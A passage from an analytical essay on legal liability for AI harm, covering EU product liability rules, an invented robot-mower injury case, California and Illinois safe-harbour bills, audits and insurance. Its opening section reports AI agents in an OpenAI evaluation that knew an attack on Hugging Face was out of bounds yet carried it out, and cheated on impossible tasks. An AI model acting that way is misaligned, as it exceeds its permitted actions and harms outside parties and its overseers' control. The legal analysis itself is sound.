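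Hugging Face's own conduct could also come into question. Because nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, a claim for damages would probably be based on negligence, and courts can reduce an award if the victim was careless too. But a large reduction would be hard to justify on the public evidence, because the agents also used a previously unknown flaw and Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI understood what was happening.

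That leaves most of the responsibility with OpenAI, which was both the developer and the evaluator. The researchers who trained the model and the team that ran the test may blame each other, and OpenAI's managers need to know which of them was supposed to watch the agents. The distinction hardly matters to Hugging Face, because OpenAI would normally be vicariously liable for both teams.

### Anthropic and an outside test environment

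Responsibility is harder to divide when the developer and the evaluator are separate organisations. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a third party's misconfigured evaluation environment had left internet access open to Claude models. The outside evaluator had therefore contributed to the kind of risk its work was supposed to reduce.

If a model in such an environment harmed someone, the evaluator could not defend itself as METR might after a mistaken report. METR could say that it had only failed to catch someone else's mistake, but an evaluator that left a connection open would have made the mistake itself. The developer would also be responsible, since it supplied the model and probably knew more about what the model might do with internet access.

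The contract between the developer and the evaluator might require the evaluator to isolate the environment and the developer to confirm this before sending a model. If it assigned neither task, each could assume that the other had made sure the environment was isolated. An injured outsider would not be bound by the contract and could sue both, but the contract would help to decide which of them paid in the end.

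This is a reason to inspect evaluators' security as well as their independence. A quick check for internet access from inside the environment before the model runs there would catch the simplest version of the problem.

### Why motives do not move liability

The agents can seem like the culprits in METR's account, because they wrote down their reasons, many recognised that the attack was out of bounds, and most carried on. The police would want to question 700 employees who had done the same.

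But a court cannot hold a model liable. Bonta made this point in political terms when he rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines". A finding about an agent's motives explains why the software behaved as it did, but a court must still ask who had a duty to prevent the harm and whether they met it.

OpenAI could try two arguments that can work when the wrongdoer is a person, but both are weaker here. The first is that an employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who went far outside the job, as the agents plainly did. That rule still leaves the injured person an employee to sue, and here there is none. The second is that somebody else's deliberate act broke the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. It is doubtful that a court would treat OpenAI's own systems as somebody else, and even a stranger's act does not normally break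 the chain if the defendant should have guarded against that very act.

The agents' motives could strengthen the case against OpenAI. If models often cheat when a task is impossible, a company that gives thousands of them impossible tasks has more reason to expect trouble. It would therefore be more useful for a court to ask whether OpenAI knew how many of the tasks were impossible than whether the agents knew they were doing wrong.

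Motives also affect what a judge might order. Removing the impossible tasks would take away one reason for the agents to cheat, but it would do little to stop agents that attack other companies for a different reason. METR's investigation did not cover how likely such attacks are.

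## Laws that tie checking to liability in the EU and the United States

California is suing OpenAI under laws that weren't written with AI in mind. On 9 December 2026 the EU starts to apply a liability law that explicitly covers AI systems and makes it easier for injured people to prove what went wrong. Passing an audit doesn't protect a maker from liability under this law. Some American lawmakers have instead tried to make developers harder to sue if they obtain a certificate or publish a safety plan.

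### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and keeps its strict liability. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and the old law still governs earlier ones.

Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. According to the directive's recitals (the explanatory notes at the start), the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A company that puts its own name on somebody else's product also counts as the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

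Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not covered on their own, so the 300 loan applicants would receive nothing. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents. JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear any losses its agent causes, and the directive does not change that.

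### Updates and later learning

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can send updates, as the makers of most AI products can. It is not responsible if the owner fails to install a safety update.

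The same applies to products that keep learning after sale. The recitals state that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

If an update or the system's own learning substantially modifies a machine, the law treats the machine as a new product supplied on that day, and a new ten-year limit on claims begins. A machine sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new directive because of a substantial update in 2027, although courts have yet to confirm this. Anyone other than the maker who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it becomes liable as its manufacturer.

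### An injury after an update

In an invented example, Marta buys a robot lawnmower in April 2027. Its software checks camera images for people and stops the blade when the confidence score for a person is at least 35%. Customers complain that the mower keeps stopping for shrubs, so in May 2028 the maker sends out an update that raises the cut-off to 50%. In June, Marta is weeding on her knees with her back to the mower when it runs over her hand.

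She has to prove that she suffered damage, that the mower was defective and that the defect caused the damage. She can easily prove the damage with her hospital records, bills and payslips, which establish a loss of €25,000. National law determines what she can claim for pain. No presumption applies to the damage, so this part of the case is the same in all three versions below.

Marta first has to make her claim plausible, for example with photographs and the release notes for the update. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and present it in a form she can understand. If the maker kept complete logs, they show that the software's confidence score for a person was 42% for the last three seconds. The updated software did not stop the blade at that score, although the old version would have.

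The court decides whether the mower was defective by asking how much safety the public is entitled to expect. People who kneel on their own lawn can reasonably expect a mower to stop, and a warning in the manual does not make a defective product safe. The logs also establish causation. The mower was moving at half a metre a second, so it was 1.5 metres away when it first recorded a 42% reading. If the blade takes one second to stop, the old version would have stopped it while the mower was still a metre away.

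Complete logs can also help the maker. If they showed that Marta had taped over the camera, the court could reduce or refuse her compensation. But if a hacker had raised the cut-off through a security hole that made the mower defective, the maker would still owe her the full amount.

If the maker has the logs but does not obey the order to produce them, the court must presume that the mower was defective. The maker can try to rebut this presumption, but that is difficult without producing the logs. The maker cannot refuse just because the logs contain trade secrets, since the court can restrict who sees them.

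Causation is slightly less certain. The directive requires courts to presume it once a claimant has established a defect and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. A cut hand is typical of the harm caused by a mower that does not stop for people. But the text does not specify whether a presumed defect counts as an "established" one. If a court decided that it did not, Marta would need other evidence, such as a neighbour's testimony that the mower drove straight at her.

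The presumption covers only evidence that the maker has, so a maker that deleted its logs before Marta complained has nothing to disclose. Marta has three years to sue from the day she knows about the damage, the defect and whom to sue, but the AI Act normally requires companies to keep logs for only six months. A maker that deletes its logs as soon as the law allows could therefore be in a better position than one that keeps them and refuses to hand them over. Even when a company has the file, an outsider may have to prove that it does, as the Tesla case showed.

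If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for Marta to prove a defect or its causal role, even after disclosure, she need only show that it is likely, and the court then presumes it. According to the European Union, she would not have to explain how the AI works to qualify for this presumption. The court would also presume a defect if the law required the mower to record logs and it had no means of doing so.

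If a mandatory safety rule requires the blade to stop before a person comes within 30 centimetres, Marta's lawyer can have a laboratory test her mower with a kneeling dummy. If the mower fails, the court presumes a defect because the rule is meant to prevent this kind of injury. It can then presume that the defect caused the injury, since the cut is typical of that fault. The maker could still win by proving that something else caused the injury, for example that Marta had reached under a stationary mower and started the blade herself.

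The presumption applies only if the broken rule is mandatory and is meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Failing to meet ISO/IEC 42001 would not create the presumption, because the standard is voluntary. A breach of a data protection rule would not help Marta either, because the rule addresses a different risk. The AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products could eventually support many such claims, but the EU has postponed them until August 2028, two months after her accident.

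| | Complete logs | Logs withheld | Safety rule breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Marta proves it | Marta proves it | Marta proves it |
| Defect | Marta proves it from the logs | Court presumes it | Court presumes it |
| Causation | The logs show that the old version would have stopped | Court probably presumes it | Court presumes it if the injury is typical |
| Maker's best reply | Marta was partly at fault | Produce the logs after all | Something else caused the injury |

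### What a clean audit report would change

If an outside auditor examined the mower in January 2028 and found nothing wrong, the report would cover the old version, not the new cut-off. It could even help Marta by showing that the mower was safe until the maker changed it.

A clean report on the new version would be more useful to the maker, but passing an audit is still not one of the seven defences the directive lists. The maker could use the auditor's tests to argue that the mower does stop for people, though the strength of that argument would depend on the number of tests. If the auditor put a kneeling dummy in front of the mower 200 times and it stopped every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

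The maker might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, which is a defence in most member states. The court would judge this by the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not by what the maker or its auditor knew. An auditor's failure to find the defect is therefore weak evidence that nobody could have found it, particularly if an afternoon's testing with a dummy would have revealed it.

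A member state could not pass a law that protects the maker because it was audited, since the European Union forbids national laws and contracts that limit the maker's liability toward the injured person. The audit could still matter in a dispute between companies. If another firm supplied the vision software, Marta could claim the whole sum from either that firm or the maker, and whichever paid could use the audit to argue about how much the other should contribute.

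### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in September 2022 for claims that depend on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume causation. It could have helped people whose losses the Product Liability Directive does not cover, and people with a claim against a careless user of an AI system rather than its maker.

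The proposal never had much support. The European Parliament's committee on the internal market thought it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. In Paris, the US vice president, JD Vance, had just criticised EU regulation of AI, but the proposal was already in trouble, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The formal notice of withdrawal followed on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025)).

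These claims now depend on the law of each country. A rejected loan applicant has to find a national rule that covers financial loss, prove that the bank or the model's maker was at fault, and obtain the records under that country's procedure. Two applicants in different countries who were rejected by the same model could get different results, much as PIP's victims did.

The argument restarted after the Hugging Face break-in. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that national governments had been very reluctant to take the proposal forward, and that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered some of the same issues. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) contrasts this with the view of Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act. Benifei says that fines under the Act punish companies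 but don't compensate victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation. He is right about the gap, though Síkela may well be right that governments would not have agreed to fill it.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a new liability act that also covers testing and development. This could matter in cases like the break-in, because a maker has a defence under the Product Liability Directive if it never put the product on the market or into service, and the model behind most of the attack was for research. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive anyway, because it is a company. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation. Her argument concerns the cost to industry and does not address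 Benifei's point about compensation.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813, described in the state Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), contained one of the broadest *safe harbours* yet proposed for AI companies. The Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence against any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

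The defence covered the developer and everyone who used the product. The committee gave the example of a taxi company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered damages from either the taxi company or the developer.

Fathom, which hoped to become one of the certifiers, sponsored the bill. Twenty-one individuals also supported it, including academics who argued that government agencies cannot keep up with AI and that independent experts could revise standards faster. Among the opponents, consumer lawyers and child-safety groups objected to the immunity, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology association TechNet complained of vague criteria and too little industry involvement. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presented the bill as a bargain in which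 developers who chose to meet the standards would become eligible for certain legal protections.

McNerney agreed to weaken the protection before the committee voted. A certificate would now create only a *rebuttable presumption* that the developer had taken due care, which a court would accept until the other side produced evidence against it. This would give developers little benefit, because someone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness, and in a strict liability case the developer's care does not matter. The committee then approved the bill by ten votes to none, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

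The bill no longer contained even the presumption when the legislature passed it on 30 August 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. Companies do not have to hire one. The organisations may charge the companies they assess, but their fee may not depend on the result.

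If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's compliance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The wording refers to whether an audit took place, not what it found, so a developer could try to cite a good report, and an injured person could try to cite a bad one that the developer ignored.

### Illinois SB 3444

In 2026 the Illinois General Assembly considered a different safe harbour, one that required no outside check. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) covered only "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to be caused by a frontier model that either helped someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction or, without meaningful human involvement, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

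A developer that had not caused such a disaster intentionally or recklessly would not have been liable for it if the developer had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on its test results. The protocol had to state "whether and how" the developer used third parties to assess risk, so a developer could have met this condition by writing that it did not use any. It could have redacted both documents to protect trade secrets. It could also have qualified by agreeing to the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models or by letting a US federal agency evaluate its models.

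The shield would have protected developers from liability only for the largest disasters. A developer whose carelessness led to 100 deaths might have been protected, but could still have been sued successfully if the number were 99. Supporters could argue that a single enormous claim might bankrupt a company, but the victims would at least have received some compensation first.

OpenAI backed the bill, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Two legal scholars also criticised it. Anat Lior said that people who engage in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind. Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would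 get almost complete protection in return for very little.

The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May (BillTrack50, 2026), and it never passed the chamber. OpenAI later endorsed SB 315, the Illinois law that requires outside audits (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

| Law or bill | What a company must do | Effect on a claim for injury |
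|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Obtain a private certificate | Claim fails unless the misconduct was intentional |
| SB 3444 | Publish a protocol and test report | Claim for a critical harm fails unless the developer was at least reckless |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Obtain a private certificate | Court presumes due care until it sees contrary evidence |
| SB 813, as signed | Have an audit that follows an identified standard | Court weighs the audit with everything else |
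| EU Product Liability Directive | Nothing earns protection | Maker is liable for a defect however careful it was |

Several recent proposals in Congress would increase liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users when people misuse advanced models.

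### Should passing a check protect a developer?

A voluntary audit costs money and may produce a document that helps somebody sue, so a company may decide against one. New York employers seem to have reacted this way to bias audits. Supporters of safe harbours are right that this problem exists, and they want to offer companies immunity in return for auditing. But the California committee thought that a certificate might be attractive enough without immunity, because customers and government buyers would trust it. A legislature can also require the audit, as Illinois has done, and then it does not need to offer immunity.

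Immunity also removes a reason to be careful after the audit. Suppose a certified developer faces a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million in injuries, an average of $500,000 a year, and could halve that risk with a fix that costs $100,000 a year. If the developer is liable, the fix is worth making because it saves $250,000 a year in expected damages, but with complete immunity it saves the developer nothing, and the people who might be injured bear the whole risk. The committee feared that companies would even avoid examining certified products, so that nobody could later accuse them of causing harm intentionally.

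Developers have a better case when they ask for a clear standard of care. At present, a jury decides after an accident what was reasonable, and another jury might decide differently. A developer that wants to behave well would like to know beforehand how much testing is enough. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts already consider whether a company followed industry standards, so a good standard would influence them without any change in the law. That is true, but it leaves the developer with some uncertainty. Either the developer or the injured person has to bear the cost of that uncertainty, and the developer can more easily insure against it or include it in its prices.

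Another problem is who sets the standard. Under the first version of SB 813, certifiers would have competed for customers, so a developer could have chosen the most lenient one. The Attorney General could have revoked a certifier's designation, but each certifier would have audited its own independence. PIP's certifier had a reputation to protect, which weakens any argument by supporters that reputation would keep certifiers careful. French courts made that certifier pay for careless work. A similar rule would have been a stronger safeguard and given victims someone to sue if the developer were immune, but the bill did not include one.

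Certificates also go out of date. SB 813 required certifiers to specify which updates would need a new certificate. If such a scheme had covered Marta's mower, her right to compensation could have depended on whether a change from 35% to 50% was large enough to need one. The certifier, whose customer was the developer, would have decided that before anyone was hurt.

Legislatures have better options than full immunity. California's final law treats an audit as evidence of care, so a court can ask which version the auditor examined, what the developer disclosed and what it did about the findings. A legislature could go further and presume due care, but only for the exact version the auditor tested and only if the developer withheld nothing important. It could also reward care by letting a good audit protect a company from punitive damages, while still requiring the company to compensate the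 victim.

Lawmakers can limit liability for disasters while guaranteeing compensation, as the US does for nuclear power. It caps operators' liability but requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. SB 3444 limited liability without creating such a fund.

### Audit reports as evidence against the company

An audit can help someone who sues the company that paid for it, as with the March report in the loan example. If the mower's auditor had written in January, "Retest with kneeling people before changing the cut-off", Marta could use that sentence in a negligence case to show that a cheap precaution was available and that the maker had four months to take it. A company that commissions an audit and ignores it can therefore be worse off in court than one that never commissioned one.

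Fixing the problem improves the company's position only if it is done in time. US federal courts do not allow a claimant to use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence or a defect, because that could discourage companies from making them. The EU directive has a milder rule, under which a later update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. Neither rule protects a company that received a warning before the accident and did nothing.

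Some companies respond by having their lawyers commission the tests. Legal privilege can then keep the results secret, as it has for Workday's bias tests. The European Union also tells courts to protect privileged material when they order disclosure, so a maker that withholds a privileged test report would probably not trigger the presumption of defect. Privilege is much less likely to cover a mower's ordinary logs, because they exist whether or not a lawyer asks for them.

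When an audit is legally privileged, engineers may write more frankly because they expect only the company's lawyers to read it, and the company may test for problems it would otherwise have avoided looking for. But the lawyers may also restrict who sees the findings, so the people who could fix a fault may never hear of it. A company normally cannot show a court the favourable parts of a privileged report and keep the rest secret. If it wants both a confidential diagnosis and evidence of its care, it may need two separate audits.

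Legally required audits are harder to keep secret, since their purpose is to inform regulators or the public, not to obtain legal advice. The auditor and the company may therefore negotiate over wording, and "the cut-off is unsafe" can become "management may wish to consider further testing". Lawmakers could reduce the pressure to soften findings by extending the American rule on repairs, so that claimants could use an audit finding only if the company had not fixed the problem within, say, 60 days. The company would then have a reason to ask for clear findings and act on them quickly.

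### What an insurer would want to know

A liability insurer pays when its customer causes harm, so unlike most certifiers, it loses money if it is too lenient. Insurers therefore have a financial interest in accurate audits and seem likely to support good auditors, at least for harms they would have to pay for.

Suppose the mower's maker has 50,000 machines in use, each machine has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously injuring someone in a year, and each injury costs €60,000. The insurer can expect an average of one claim every two years, or €30,000 a year. A bad update can reach every machine at once, which ordinary mechanical faults usually do not. If an update made injuries 20 times as likely, the insurer could expect ten claims a year, costing €600,000.

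The insurer can learn little about that danger from a certificate that the mower was safe in January. It would be more interested in how the maker tests updates, whether it sends them to a few hundred machines first, and how quickly it can undo one. It would also want the rates of near misses and failed stops, since it cannot calculate a premium from a statement that "nothing has come to our attention". The policy might require the maker to report major changes, and allow the insurer to refuse to pay if the maker had described its testing falsely.

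Insurers can overlook some risks. They have little reason to worry about losses above a policy's maximum payout. The EU directive does not let member states cap the maker's liability, so the maker would owe the rest and might be unable to pay the injured person. Competition can also lead insurers to accept weak evidence in a new market, and they have few past AI claims from which to learn the true cost. The European Commission has to report on the availability of product liability insurance by 9 December 2030, when it first reviews the directive.
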